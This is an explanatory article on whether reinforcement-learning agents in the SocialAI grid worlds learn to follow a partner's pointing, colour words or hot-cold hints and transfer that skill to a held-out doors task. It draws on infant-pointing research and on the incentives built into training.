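# Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn social cues such as pointing and transfer them to new situations

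## What it means for an agent to understand pointing

Pointing directs another person's attention to a place or a thing. Infants begin to point and to follow adults' pointing around their first birthday, and developmental psychologists have argued for decades over how much infants must understand about other minds to do either. Since about 2021, a few AI research groups have studied a related problem in computer programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program can learn to go where a partner points. It may have learned something about pointing that applies to new objects and tasks, or only a habit that works in the situations where it practised.

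### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, when things go well. *The SocialAI school* (2024), an article that presents a free software tool for such experiments, uses very simple environments. The agent occupies one square of a gridded room. At every step it receives an observation, a block of numbers that encodes the objects in the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it. It then turns left or right, steps forward, operates the object ahead, stops, or does nothing. Suppose the room contains two boxes, one of which hides an apple. Eating the apple earns the reward, which shrinks with the number of steps taken. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent eats the apple, chooses to stop, or reaches 80 steps. If the agent opens the wrong box, called the distractor, both boxes lock and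 it cannot reach the apple in that episode.

The room also contains a scripted partner, called the peer. Typically the peer turns toward the agent, waits until the agent looks back, then moves to a spot in line with the correct box and points at the box. The peer's arm is represented only by one number in the code for the peer. This number gives the direction of the point relative to the agent and is zero when the peer is not pointing.

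The agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Each episode starts with a situation drawn from the training distribution, which sets the situations the agent practises in and how often each occurs. The article's agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes actions more probable if they brought more reward than expected and less probable if they brought less. It also restrains how much a single update changes these probabilities, because a big change based on a few episodes can ruin a working policy.

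If the agent learns to respond to the peer's point in a certain way, it does so because that response led to apples in the training distribution. Nothing in this procedure rewards the agent for knowing what a point means.

### Why pointing makes a good test

Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) write in *A New Look at Infant Pointing* that, by itself, "pointing is nothing". In their example, two friends are walking and chatting about the weather when one stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. The other sees the bicycle clearly but is still mystified. The gesture could refer to the whole bicycle, its colour or its unusual seat. Even if it refers to the whole bicycle, the one pointing might be recommending it for purchase, proposing to steal it, or warning that its owner, a former boyfriend, is nearby. A wave or a nod has a more or less fixed meaning in a given culture,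 but a point only indicates a direction, and the rest of its meaning depends on what the two people share.

Pointing is a social cue, meaning behaviour by another agent that carries information useful for a task. Gazes and demonstrations are other examples. Pointing is useful to experimenters because the cue can stay the same while the right response changes. When the peer points at a box, the agent should open the box; when it points at a lever, the agent should pull the lever, which opens a door in front of the apple. An experimenter can therefore leave one kind of object out of pointing practice and introduce it later as a held-out task. The agent shows transfer if it uses the cue correctly there without further training.

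### Three things the agent may have learned

Suppose a trained agent almost always opens the box the peer points at. At least three quite different policies would produce this behavior.

(a) The agent may have a separate habit for each kind of object. The observation includes a code for the object's type, and the network can tie its response to that code. For example, if the peer points left and there is a box on the left, the agent opens the box. If training also included levers, the network has a second, separate habit for levers.

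(b) The agent may have a general directional rule, "use whatever lies along the arm". The type of object then affects how the agent operates it, but not which object it chooses.

(c) It may infer what the peer wants it to know. It would reason that the peer has seen where the apple is, is trying to help, and is drawing attention to this box, so the apple must be in it.

All three collect the same reward in training, so a training score, however high, cannot separate them. They come apart once the situation changes.

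| Change | (a) Habit per object | (b) Directional rule | (c) Inference about the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors replace the two boxes | Picks a door at random | Uses the door in line with the arm | Uses the door in line with the arm |
| The arm swings toward a box by accident | Opens that box | Opens that box | Disregards the arm |
| The apple moved while the peer was away, the agent saw the move, and the peer points at the old box | Opens the old box | Opens the old box | Opens the new box |

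An agent that has never operated a door will fail a test with two doors for reasons unrelated to pointing, so it must first practise on an asocial version of the task, with one door and no peer. After that practice, a score near one half counts against both the directional rule and the inference, but a high score would not distinguish between them. *The SocialAI school* describes success with the doors as requiring an inference about the peer's intended meaning. This seems too strong, because a policy that goes wherever the arm points would also succeed. The distinction made little difference to the result, since the agents fell from 95.2% in training to 45.2% on the doors, about what guessing would give. A real network also need not match any of the three descriptions exactly. It could follow points to boxes and to anything with a similar code, and to nothing else, which would put it between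 (a) and (b).

An agent can respond differently to an accidental arm movement and a real point only if something in the observation distinguishes them, such as the peer looking elsewhere or not making eye contact. The agent can then pass the test with a slightly longer directional rule, following the arm only if the peer has just made eye contact, without inferring anything about intentions. It might even pass because a point without eye contact never came up in training, so the network has no response ready for it. But the longer rule is harder to learn than it sounds. In a further experiment in *The SocialAI school*, the peer gave informative cues after eye contact and random, misleading ones otherwise, and the agent did not discriminate between them well enough to solve the task.

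The mistaken peer is the most demanding case and the easiest to set up badly. If the agent has no information of its own about the apple, opening the box the peer points at is sensible on all three readings, so the test cannot distinguish them. If the agent watched the apple move, it may rely on what it saw and ignore the arm, again without inferring what the peer believes. A cleaner design would have the agent fetch something for the peer. The peer watches an apple go into the left box and a pear into the right, and the two are swapped while it is away. The peer comes back, wants the apple, and points left. An agent that follows the arm brings the pear. Having seen the swap helps the agent work out which fruit the peer wants only if it combines what it saw with a record of what the peer saw. *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication* (Southgate,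 Chevallier and Csibra, 2010) reported an ability of this sort in infants, but FORRT's page of the same title, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one later attempt, by Wenzel and colleagues in 2020, and marks it as failed.

There is little reason to expect reward alone to produce (c) in the simplest worlds. If the peer is always right and never moves its arm by accident, an agent that models the peer's knowledge collects no more apples than one that follows the arm. Modelling the peer's knowledge increases reward only when training includes peers who are sometimes mistaken or distracted.

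### Tomasello's account and its leaner rivals

Reading (c) comes from a theory about people. According to Tomasello and colleagues, someone who points has several layered intentions. She wants the other person to attend to something (the referential intention) so that he will know, do or feel something as a result (the social intention). She also wants it to be common knowledge between them that she wants his attention there (the communicative intention), which prompts him to look for her reason. The recipient works backward through these intentions. In the two-box game, he would reason roughly as follows: she is pointing for my benefit; she wants me to attend to the left box; we both know that I am looking for the apple; the only reason for showing me that box that is relevant to our search is that the apple is inside. The inference is recursive because he is reasoning about what she intends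 him to think.

The knowledge must be shared in the sense that both people know that they both have it. In the bicycle example, suppose the friend has secretly been wanting a special kind of tyre, and the bicycle has that kind. He will still not take the point to be about the tyres, because the person pointing could not know of his wish. Tomasello and colleagues hold that infants of 12 to 18 months already use such common ground to interpret points. Part of their evidence is that 14-month-olds use an adult's point to find a hidden toy, but do not use the same extended finger when she is absorbed in inspecting her wrist. Another part is that 18-month-olds respond to the same point by tidying a toy away or by stacking it, depending on which game they had been playing with that adult.

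D'Entremont and Seamans, in *Do Infants Need Social Cognition to Act Socially?*, a commentary published alongside that article, accept most of these findings but reject the inference. They think a one-year-old needs only to notice whether an adult is engaged, and can tell this from outward signs: open eyes, no barrier in the way, and no appearance of distraction. On their account, infants have learned from experience that adults who show these signs tend to do something interesting with nearby objects. An adult inspecting her wrist looks distracted, so the infant does not follow her finger. The commentary also points out that infant and adult in the experiments had always shared the same history with the toys, so an infant guided by its own experience would behave just like one guided by the adult's. When MacPherson and Moore separated the two histories, 12-month-olds handed over the toy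 that was new to themselves and 18-month-olds the toy that was new to the adult. The disagreement is partly about age, since D'Entremont and Seamans think children come to understand other people's experience at 18 to 24 months.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a more general version of the lean view, although she writes about gaze following and argues against a different theory, which holds that infants inherit a specific receptiveness to teaching. In *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, Heyes (2016) argues that general-purpose learning mechanisms could produce gaze following and also make it depend on eye contact. An infant would only have to learn that looking where an adult looks is rewarded more often when the adult has just looked at the infant. Several groups have built working models of this idea. *Gaze following*, an earlier modelling paper, derives the skill from reward-driven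 learning, habituation and some perceptual preferences. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, simulated it with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

So the lean theory of infants is, in part, a theory that infants are reinforcement learners. In terms of the two boxes, it credits them with reading (b) plus learned conditions on when to apply it. This makes it hard to establish (c) by behaviour alone, since a conditional rule could have produced almost any single success. Data that fit a lean account make the richer assumption unnecessary, but as Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, they do not refute it, because an infant whose behaviour reinforcement can explain may still understand intentions.

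Experimenters write an agent's training distribution, so they can check whether a given conditional rule could be learned from it. This is harder with infants, because nobody has a complete record of what a 14-month-old has seen adults do with their hands.

An artificial agent also may not need to meet Tomasello's standard. *The SocialAI school* draws heavily on his work but says that an artificial system need not work the way humans do. It gives the example of driving, in which people track several moving objects at once. Engineers might build a self-driving car without that ability as an intermediate step, or with a version of it that need not resemble the human one. The same would apply to inferring a partner's intentions. The agent would still have to behave as competently, so one that guesses between two doors fails however it is supposed to work inside. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač,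 Portelas and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, calls generalisation tests crucial for distinguishing robust social skill from heuristic policies, which rely on rules of thumb.

### Following a point and making one

Understanding a pointing gesture and producing one are separate abilities, and much of the dispute about infants concerns production. Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra (2007), in *Infant pointing*, agree with Tomasello that infants point to communicate but dispute the motives he attributes to them. Kettner (2021), in *An Investigation of Early Forms of Index Finger Extension and Joint Engagement*, finds no consensus on the gesture's origin, and argues that infants start by touching things with the index finger and only gradually learn to expect a response from others. Among the 33 caregiver-infant pairs in that study, infants who explored more with the index finger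 at 9 months pointed more at 12 months.

Great apes can evidently follow a point without understanding what it means. Those that follow a human's point to the correct bucket typically fail to conclude that the food is in it, as Tomasello and colleagues report. Yet captive chimpanzees come to point without explicit training, according to *Understanding the Point of Chimpanzee Pointing*, while wild ones almost never do.

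In *The SocialAI school*, only the peer has a pointing action, so even an agent that followed points without error could not point itself. Learning one role in an interaction also does not seem to teach an agent the other role. In a separate experiment in the same article, two partners had to pass a marble across a room, and the experimenters trained agents to receive it before moving them to the passing role. These agents took slightly longer to learn to pass than agents that had only practised alone with the marble, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for the peer to go first.

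## Training on five pointing tasks and testing on a sixth

The two-door experiment is probably the most direct test so far of whether an agent can transfer its use of pointing to a new kind of object. Grgur Kovač, Rémy Portelas, Peter Ford Dominey and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a group centred on the French research institute Inria, reported it in *The SocialAI school*, a 2023 preprint published in October 2024. Their agents learned to follow a peer's points to five kinds of object and practised separately on a single door. When the researchers then put two doors in the room and had the peer point at one, the agents did no better than chance. The cause of the failure is unclear because several things changed between practice and test.

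### Earlier agents that ignored their partners

A few years earlier, the group could not have run this test because its agents did not learn to use a partner's help even in training. In *SocialAI*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) built six small grid worlds with scripted partners, plus a seventh that mixed the six. They trained PPO agents on each for 30 million steps, using 16 seeds (independent runs that start from different random numbers).

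In two of these worlds, the agent had to leave the room by the correct one of four doors and could learn which one only by asking someone. In one of them, the agent met one of twelve characters, each of whom wanted to be approached differently, for instance by standing close or with a poke. PPO agents got out in 25% of episodes in both worlds, the same rate as choosing a door at random. The researchers also trained agents that could not observe the partner, and these scored 25% and 24%, so the ordinary agents were almost certainly ignoring the partner. In another world, where the partner waited for eye contact before pressing the button that unlocked the exit and walking out, the agents never succeeded.

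The agents could use a partner, though. One of the four-door rooms contained a guide who lied. When the researchers removed that guide, agents with an extra reward for exploring learned to solve the room.

The 2021 work also included a small test of transfer. Agents first learned to leave a room through a door that a helper unlocks, and did so almost perfectly within two million steps. The researchers then gave them the helper's job without further training, and their success rate fell to 15% or less. The agents kept acting as though they had to leave, and sometimes pressed the right switch by accident.

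### The rooms and the agent

For the pointing experiment, the group used the redesigned rooms described earlier, in which the peer points only after eye contact and the agent gets one try at the right object. The software generates a new room for each episode from a tree of settings that determine the kind of object, the type of cue and what the agent must do before it gets the cue. This makes it hard to succeed by memorising a layout.

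The agent observes the peer as a short list of numbers. These encode the peer's position, colour and last action, where it is looking, the direction of its arm relative to the agent, and whether it is cooperative or competitive.

There are six kinds of problem, and the agent gets at the apple differently in each:

- In the boxes problem, it opens the right box and the apple appears in its place.
- In the switches problem, it flips the right switch, which unlocks a box with the apple in it.
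- In the levers problem, it pulls the right lever, which opens a door in front of the apple.
- In the marble problem, it pushes a marble onto the right generator, a device that produces the apple.
- In the generators problem, it pushes the right generator itself.
- In the doors problem, it opens the right door.

So the same gesture already calls for different actions during training. With the marble, for example, the agent has to go to the marble first and push it toward the generator the peer points at, instead of walking straight to the generator. An agent that learns all the training tasks might be expected to pick up what they have in common.

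The agent is a PPO network with a memory of 128 numbers. It needs the memory because it can lose sight of the peer when it turns toward an object. During training, it also gets a bonus for seeing many different things within an episode, which encourages it to look around.

### Practice and test

The agent trained on five problems that each had two objects and a pointing peer: boxes, switches, levers, marble and generators. It also trained on an asocial version of the sixth problem, doors, with one door and no peer. The test had two doors and a peer that pointed at the correct one.

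| | Five pointing problems, in training | Doors, in training | Doors, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer in the room | Yes | No | Yes |
| Objects to choose from | Two | One | Two |
| Can the agent choose wrongly? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the agent should do first | Make eye contact and wait for the point | Go to the door | Make eye contact and wait for the point |

The agent has learned how to work a door from the asocial doors, so in the test it only has to combine that skill with its ability to use a point. In a separate experiment on imitation, the group deliberately left out the door practice to test whether an agent could learn how a door works by watching the peer use one, and found that it could not.

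Averaged over eight seeds, the agents succeeded in 95.2% of episodes on the training problems and 45.2% on the two doors.

The training score shows that the agents used the peer, and so had got past the problem of 2021. Suppose the six training problems came up equally often and all counted toward the average. An agent that ignored the peer would then get the single door right every time and the other five problems right half the time, scoring about 58%. An agent that used the peer for four kinds of object and guessed on the fifth could reach about 92% at most. Since the eight runs averaged 95.2%, at most four of them can have been guessing on one or more kinds of object.

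An agent that opens doors competently but chooses at random would score 50% in the test, since it gets only one try. The actual score is slightly lower, and the researchers conclude that the agents were guessing, although the score is an average over eight runs and the agents may have behaved quite differently in each. Overall, the researchers conclude that the agent can learn to infer what a point means in a familiar context but cannot generalise to new social contexts.

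Both parts of this claim seem a little too strong. As explained earlier, agents can reach the training score without inferring any meaning. "New social contexts" is also a broad phrase, since the group held out only doors. The agents might have done better on switches, for example, after training on the other five tasks.

### The same test with spoken cues

In two more versions of the experiment, the peer spoke instead of pointing. The training problems, the asocial doors and the eye contact stayed the same, but the exploration bonus rewarded hearing different words.

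In the colour version, the peer names the colour of the correct object. The agent has to learn that "red" sometimes means opening the red box and sometimes means pushing a marble onto the red generator. In the feedback version, the peer says "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" or "Hot" at every step, depending on how close the agent is to the correct object.

| Cue | Success in training | Two doors |
|---|---|---|
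| Pointing | 95.2% | 45.2% |
| Colour word | 95.9% | Failed to generalise |
| Hot/cold feedback | 71.4% | Failed to generalise |

*The SocialAI school* plots the door scores for the spoken cues but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The training average for feedback is low because two of the eight runs became unstable and ended at zero. If those two contributed nothing, the other six averaged about 95%, so feedback was about as learnable as the other cues when training stayed stable. A score of zero is also much worse than guessing. Those two agents had stopped getting apples at all, so their failure on the doors is not evidence for or against transfer.

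The spoken versions also make some explanations of the pointing failure less likely. One such explanation is that the agent had trouble working out which door the arm was aimed at, perhaps because doors sit differently in the room from boxes. But the colour version involves no directions. The agent only has to match a word to an object's colour, which the observation encodes in the same way for every kind of object.

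The agent failed even in the colour version, where at every step it receives the full history of what the peer has said. Forgetting the cue on the way to the door should therefore not explain that failure.

All three versions introduced the doors in training the same way and presented them in the test the same way. A cause in this shared design would be the simpler explanation, though each version may have failed for a different reason.

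### What changed all at once

An ideal test of transfer would change only the kind of object the peer points at, but the doors test changed at least four things.

(1) The agent had never had a peer's help with a door it could open itself. It had seen a door and a peer together in the levers problem, where the correct lever opens a door while the peer is in the room. That door may well be coded for the network as a different type of object from an ordinary door. In a text version of the rooms, which the group wrote for language models, it appears as a "remotedoor". If so, the agent had never seen the code for an ordinary door alongside a peer. If the two doors share a code, the agent had learned that a door in a room with a peer opens with a lever, which doesn't help in the test either.

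(2) There were two doors. In practice there had been one, and the agent had never had to choose between doors.

(3) In the test, a door could be wrong, whereas every door the agent had opened during its door practice had led to an apple. The agent had learned from boxes and levers that choosing the wrong one of a pair locks both, but it had to extend this rule to doors. That is a generalisation about the rules of the game, unrelated to pointing.

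(4) The best way to begin changed between practice and the test. When the agent practised with a door, it did best by going straight to the apple, because the reward shrinks with every step. In the test, it first had to find the peer, look at it and wait.

Some of these changes are unavoidable, because if the agent had practised choosing between two doors with a pointing peer, there would have been nothing left to test. But they do not all have to be introduced at once. For example, the agent could have practised with two doors, an apple behind each, and no peer. It would then have been used to seeing two doors without having learned which one to choose when a peer points.

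### Why the agents may have failed

The following explanations come from an analysis of the study's design, and the researchers do not discuss them. All are compatible with the reported scores, and more than one could be true.

The agents may have learned a separate habit for each kind of object, which is the explanation closest to the researchers' own conclusion. The agents went through a great many episodes, but every point they saw was directed at one of the same five kinds of object. They therefore had only five examples from which to learn that pointing works for any object.

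Alternatively, the agents may have gone to a door before the peer pointed. In training, they had learned to open a door whenever there was one, and to make eye contact and wait whenever there was a peer. Both policies had always worked, and no training episode had put them in conflict, so the agents had never been rewarded for choosing one over the other. If they followed the door policy, they would have opened whichever door they reached first and been right about half the time. The peer would never have pointed, because it points only after eye contact. An agent with a fully general understanding of pointing would get the same score if it behaved this way.

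Some indirect evidence suggests that agents trained like this carry their opening moves into new situations. In the 2021 test with the helper, the agents kept trying to leave the room. The habit of waiting that the researchers suspected in the marble-passing experiment would be another example. The imitation experiment offers similar evidence. Agents with a small exploration bonus solved the training problems without using the peer, because they could learn how each object worked by trying it. So agents skip the peer when they don't need it, and they never needed it when there was a single door.

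Counting how often the agents made eye contact in the doors test would be a fairly easy way to check this explanation. The group reported that kind of figure for the training problems in the imitation experiment, but for the doors test with pointing it reported success rates. If the agents rarely made eye contact, we can infer very little from the 45.2% about what they had learned about pointing. If they usually did, this explanation is wrong and separate habits become much more likely.

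Alternatively, the agents may have noticed the pointing but had no reason to think it mattered. They had missed the apple half the time when they ignored the peer's advice about boxes, but they had never been given advice about doors or faced a wrong door. A person would probably reason that two doors are like two boxes, and that a helper who points at one must have a purpose. But that requires drawing an analogy between the problems as well as understanding the gesture, and the test doesn't show which of the two abilities the agents lacked.

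Finally, the agents may have learned something partly general that failed on an unfamiliar combination of inputs. A network that has learned to handle a peer and a door separately may not handle both at once, because it never trained on the combination. Such an agent might follow points to a new object whose code resembled that of a box, or do well on doors after a few practice episodes with a peer. An agent with five fully separate habits would have to learn the doors from scratch. The agents had no further training on the two doors, so the test does not distinguish between these cases.

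Of these explanations, separate habits and a rush to the nearest door seem the most plausible. If the agents had separate habits, they had learned nothing about pointing beyond the objects they trained on. If they rushed to the nearest door, they may have learned a good deal about pointing but never used it. Either way, the researchers are right that this training did not produce an agent that can be relied on to use a peer's point with a new object. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to use such an agent, but it doesn't establish what the agent had learned.

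### Work since 2024

A short search in October 2026 found no replications or variations of the doors test from 2025 or 2026. As far as that search shows, the result still rests on eight training runs by one group. The code is open, so others could repeat the experiment or change one feature of the test at a time.

Recent work on pointing with reinforcement learning seems to be mostly about producing pointing gestures. *Towards Context-Aware Human-like Pointing Gestures with RL Motion Imitation* (2025) trains a simulated body to point. The reward depends on simple geometry, namely the target's position relative to the body part that points. The researchers plan to add context to the reward, and suggest that checking whether the pointed-at object can be recognised could be key. This check would bring the gesture's recipient into training, but the recipient would judge the agent's pointing rather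 than be trained itself.

*Poivre* (2025) uses "pointing" in yet another sense, to mean marking the right spot in a picture. A model that takes in images and text learns by reinforcement to do this and to correct its first attempt. It beat the strongest earlier model on the Point-Bench benchmark by 2.7 percentage points, and the improvement carried over to robotics images although the model had no explicit training on robotics data. This is transfer to a new kind of picture, but the model does not have to interpret a partner's gesture.

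## Making the cue worth learning

The pointing agents learned to use the peer because they did badly without it. The correct box changed from episode to episode, only the peer revealed it, and one wrong choice put the apple out of reach. Without these conditions, an agent may get more reward by ignoring its partner, and reinforcement learning will then teach it to do so. Testing such an agent for transfer makes little sense, since it hasn't learned to use the cue.

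### The price of a wrong choice

The SocialAI software extends MiniGrid, a free package for building grid worlds. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, gives the usual reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for success and 0 for failure. SocialAI may well use the same rule, but *The SocialAI school* specifies only that the reward shrinks with the number of steps, so the example below assumes it. With SocialAI's limit of 80 steps, an agent that eats the apple at step t earns

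1 − 0.9 × t/80

and every step of delay costs it about 0.011.

Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes. It can guess and open one at step 10, or it can make eye contact, wait for the point, and open one at step 20. Guessing earns 0.89 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, which averages 0.44. Waiting for the point earns 0.78 every time, nearly twice the average for guessing.

Now suppose a wrong box is merely empty, and the agent loses 10 steps walking to the other one. An agent that guesses finds the apple at step 10 half the time and at step 20 the other half, and earns 0.83 on average. An agent that asks still earns 0.78. The peer's gesture is as informative as before, but the agent now earns more by guessing.

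Asking takes 10 extra steps every time, while a guess between two boxes is wrong half the time. If the agent gets a second chance, asking therefore saves steps on average only when a mistake adds more than 20. Extra boxes lower this threshold, because a guessing agent opens more wrong boxes before it finds the right one.

| Boxes | Effect of a wrong choice | Guessing | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
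| Two | Locks all the boxes | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Two | Costs 10 steps | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Three | Costs 10 steps each time | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Four | Costs 10 steps each time | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Four | Locks all the boxes | 0.22 | 0.78 |

So the cue is worth learning mainly because of the penalty for the wrong object. A designer who wants a smaller penalty can partly compensate by adding objects, moving them further apart, or having the peer respond faster.

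The penalty does nothing if the agent can get the answer elsewhere. In one of the 2021 games, a thief demanded the agent's coins, and the agent had to hand over exactly as many as the thief could see. PPO agents succeeded in 45% of episodes. Kovač and colleagues then tested what made the game hard by giving the coins in the thief's view a different code, so that the agent no longer had to work out what the thief saw. Success rose to 81%. If a designer left such a mark by accident, the agent would seem to infer what the thief saw when it had only learned to count marked coins.

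### Why agents may not learn to ask even when it pays

In the 2021 experiments with four-door rooms, asking should have earned agents far more reward than guessing, but they still ended up guessing. This is probably because an agent has to learn both how to get the cue and how to use it, and neither skill helps without the other.

Early in training, an agent that happens to make eye contact with the peer in the two-box room does not yet know what the point is for. It still opens a box at random, but at step 20 instead of step 10. Its average reward is 0.39 instead of 0.44, so PPO makes eye contact a little less probable. The agent then sees fewer points and has fewer chances to learn how to use them. Eye contact increases the average reward only once the agent picks the right box after a point more than about 57% of the time, because a correct choice at step 20 earns 0.78 and 0.57 × 0.78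 is 0.44. If the peer itself is right less than 57% of the time, even an agent that reads its gestures perfectly should guess without making eye contact.

Kovač and colleagues describe the 25% success rate as a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a much better one exists. With four doors and the same step counts, the threshold would be only about 29%. But the exchange in the room with the lying guide was much longer. The agent had to greet a wizard politely, ask him which guide was honest, find that guide and ask for directions, and completing only some of these steps wasted time.

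A harsher penalty would not necessarily help. It lowers the expected reward from guessing, but an agent that cannot succeed without the cue may get no reward early in training, leaving PPO nothing to reinforce.

### Paying the agent to look around

One way past this problem is an exploration bonus like the one the pointing agents received. The SocialAI group computed it at every step as

T × tanh( Σ C / (N(e) + 1)^M )

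Here e is an encoding, the list of numbers that describes one square of the grid. The sum runs over all the different encodings in view, and N(e) is the number of times the agent has met e so far in the current episode. The designer chooses the constants C, M and T. C is what a new encoding contributes, M determines how fast that contribution shrinks with repetition, and T caps the bonus for a single step, since tanh never exceeds 1. If C and M are both 1 and only one encoding is in view, the agent gets 0.76T the first time, 0.46T the second time and 0.10T the tenth.

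The counts reset to zero at the start of each episode. If they accumulated over all of training, the bonus would fade as the rooms became familiar, possibly before the agent had learned how the peer could be useful.

The formula has no term for peers, but an agent will usually collect more bonus by keeping a peer in view than by facing a closed box. The box's encoding stays the same from one step to the next, while the peer's changes when it turns, raises its arm or does something else. An agent that keeps the peer in view will also already be looking when the peer points. The version for spoken cues counts utterances instead of encodings.

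The group chose these two bonuses after a pilot study that compared them with random network distillation, which rewards observations that a network predicts badly, and RIDE, which rewards actions that change the agent's internal summary of its situation. The visual count did best with pointing, and the utterance count did best with colour words. The pilot used a slightly different code for the peer's directions, and the group assumed that the ranking would hold for the final code without rerunning the comparison.

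A bonus can also make an agent abandon a mediocre policy without helping it find a better one. In the full version of the room with the lying guide, the 2021 agents with a bonus ended at 12%, about half of what they would have got by picking doors at random.

Another approach is to give the agent something to learn besides how to collect reward. Ndousse and colleagues (2021, cited in *The SocialAI school*) also trained agents to predict what would happen next, and these agents learned to imitate skilled partners in navigation tasks that were hard to explore alone.

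### Too little bonus and too much

The SocialAI imitation study tested three sizes of bonus. The room contained a peer and one object, with no distractor. After eye contact, the peer used the object, ate the apple and put everything back. The agent could then get its own apple by using the object in the same way. If it used the wrong action, such as pushing a box instead of opening it, the object locked. The agent's observation included the peer's latest action, so it had the information it needed to copy the peer. The agent trained on five kinds of object and was tested on a door, which was new to it.

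With the bonus at a quarter of its full weight, the agents solved the training problems and ignored the demonstrations. At full weight, they made eye contact reliably but mostly failed to get the apple. The group also tried half weight, but the agents never learned to use the door by watching, whichever of the three weights was used.

A penalty for mistakes makes a cue worth learning only if the correct answer keeps changing. The low-bonus agents ignored the peer even though mistakes were penalized as heavily as in the pointing experiment. In that experiment the correct box changed from episode to episode, but here the correct way to use a box stayed the same. Once an agent had made enough mistakes to learn how all five objects worked, the demonstrations gave it no new information. If going straight to the box takes 10 steps and waiting for a demonstration takes 30, the agent earns 0.89 by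 going ahead and 0.66 by waiting.

With the high bonus, the opposite problem seems likely. Each step of delay reduces the assumed reward by about 0.011. As long as watching the peer adds more than that per step, the agent gets more reward by putting off eating the apple, which would also end the episode and the bonus. The group's own explanation is only that these agents focused too much on the peer. There may be a bonus weight at which agents both watch and act, but with only five objects to memorise, an agent that has learned to act has little reason to keep watching.

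Similar problems arise in research on robots that move among people. *OPENSOCINT* (Sanchez, Reinke and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which an agent must reach a goal without bumping into anyone. The penalty for a collision equals the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent has a strong reason to take people into account. In preliminary experiments, the simulated people kept their distance from the agent, and it learned to make them move out of its way by heading toward them. The researchers then stopped the people from reacting to the agent. Of the four learning algorithms they compared, one produced an agent that avoided people perfectly but never reached its goal, while another produced an agent that reached the goal in most episodes.

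These agents treat people as moving obstacles and do not have to interpret their actions. Sanchez and colleagues list social cues as a future addition. Their results still show that a strong incentive to take account of people can produce behaviour that has little to do with what the designer wanted.

### Starting with easier versions

A designer can also keep the reward unchanged and make the exchange easier at first. Developmental psychologists call this scaffolding when an adult does it for a child. Wood, Bruner and Ross described it in 1976 with the example of an adult who helps a child build a pyramid from blocks, doing most of the work early on and gradually handing it over to the child.

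The SocialAI group tried this with agents that had no exploration bonus. The task covered all six problems, including doors, with two objects in each. The peer gave hot-and-cold hints only after the agent said "Help, please" during eye contact. The agent could form 64 sentences from four templates and 16 words or phrases, and only that one prompted the hints.

The group trained the agents in three ways, with eight seeds each:

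- Some agents practised the full task from the start. They did not learn it.
- Some first practised a mixture of easier and harder introductions, in which the peer might require eye contact, the request, both or neither. They then moved to the full task and solved it.
- Some practised the same mixture, but in half of the practice environments the peer fetched the apple for them after the introduction. They also solved the full task, and learned it faster.

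*The SocialAI school* reports that the agents practised in 18 environments, or 36 with the fetching peer. Combining six problems with four introductions would give 24, or 48 with the peer, so perhaps the agents practised only three of the introductions.

The threshold in the two-box example may explain why the easier versions helped. When the peer requires no introduction, the agent can learn to follow hints without first making eye contact, so it can already use them when an introduction becomes necessary. With the fetching peer, an agent that cannot follow any hints still gets an apple for a correct introduction, so the introduction is worth learning by itself. This is an interpretation, as the group did not test the two kinds of help separately.

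Agents also learned the same exchange with an exploration bonus. In the group's study of formats, Bruner's term for structured exchanges such as peek-a-boo, agents faced the full task from the start. Those with a bonus for new utterances reached 97.9%, while those without one failed to learn the task.

Although convenient in training, this bonus probably taught the agents part of what the hints are for, as well as encouraging them to explore. The peer gives no hints before the introduction, so an agent that asks correctly immediately earns a bonus for hearing its first "Cold". After that, the agent gets the largest bonus for words it has not yet heard in the episode. It hears "Hot" only when it is right next to the correct object, so an agent that just collects new words will end up there. With a pointing peer, the visual bonus rewards the agent for seeing the arm go up but gives it no particular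 reason to go where the arm points.

### Why a useful cue may still not transfer

These methods get an agent to use a cue in training, and a transfer test is informative only if the agent has learned to do so. In the imitation study, the low-bonus agents had learned to manage without demonstrations, so their failure with the door does not show that learned imitation fails to transfer to a new object.

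But getting an agent to use the cue is not enough. The pointing agents had both the bonus and the penalty, and they still scored at chance with two doors. Neither incentive gives an agent a reason to learn a general rule about pointing rather than a separate habit for each kind of object.

The scaffolding and formats studies do not show whether their methods help with transfer, because the agents practised on all six kinds of object, with none held out for testing. Scaffolding might help indirectly, since an agent that has met peers with different requirements might be more inclined to try asking a peer in an unfamiliar situation. But it might equally learn a separate habit for each requirement.

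A more promising change would be to make the habits stop working in training. In the imitation study, the designer could decide at random in each episode whether a box opens with a push or with the usual action, and do the same for every other object. The agent could not learn from practice how to use the box in front of it, so it would have to watch the peer. A rule like "do what the peer just did" would cover all five objects and could work on a door as well. The agent might still learn the rule separately for each object, but it would at least have learned to imitate, and a test with a door could show how far that ability extends.

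## Choosing what is new in the test

The doors test held out one kind of object. An experimenter could also hold out a room, a person, a role in the interaction or the cue itself. An agent that follows points may have a separate habit for each kind of object, follow a general directional rule, or infer what the peer wants it to know. For some kinds of novelty, all three explanations predict success, so passing the test doesn't show which is correct.

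### From new layouts to new cues

The table runs roughly from the smallest step to the largest. This order assumes that the peer is always right and that the network can distinguish the new object from those in training.

| What is new | Example | Readings that success would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The boxes and the peer stand on different squares | None |
| Room | The agent enters a kitchen it has never seen | None |
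| Person gesturing | A new volunteer points | None |
| Pairing of a known cue with a known object | The peer points at doors, which the agent can already open | Separate habits |
| Kind of object | The peer points at a machine the agent has never seen | Separate habits |
| Role | The agent has to point for the peer | Separate habits, directional rule |
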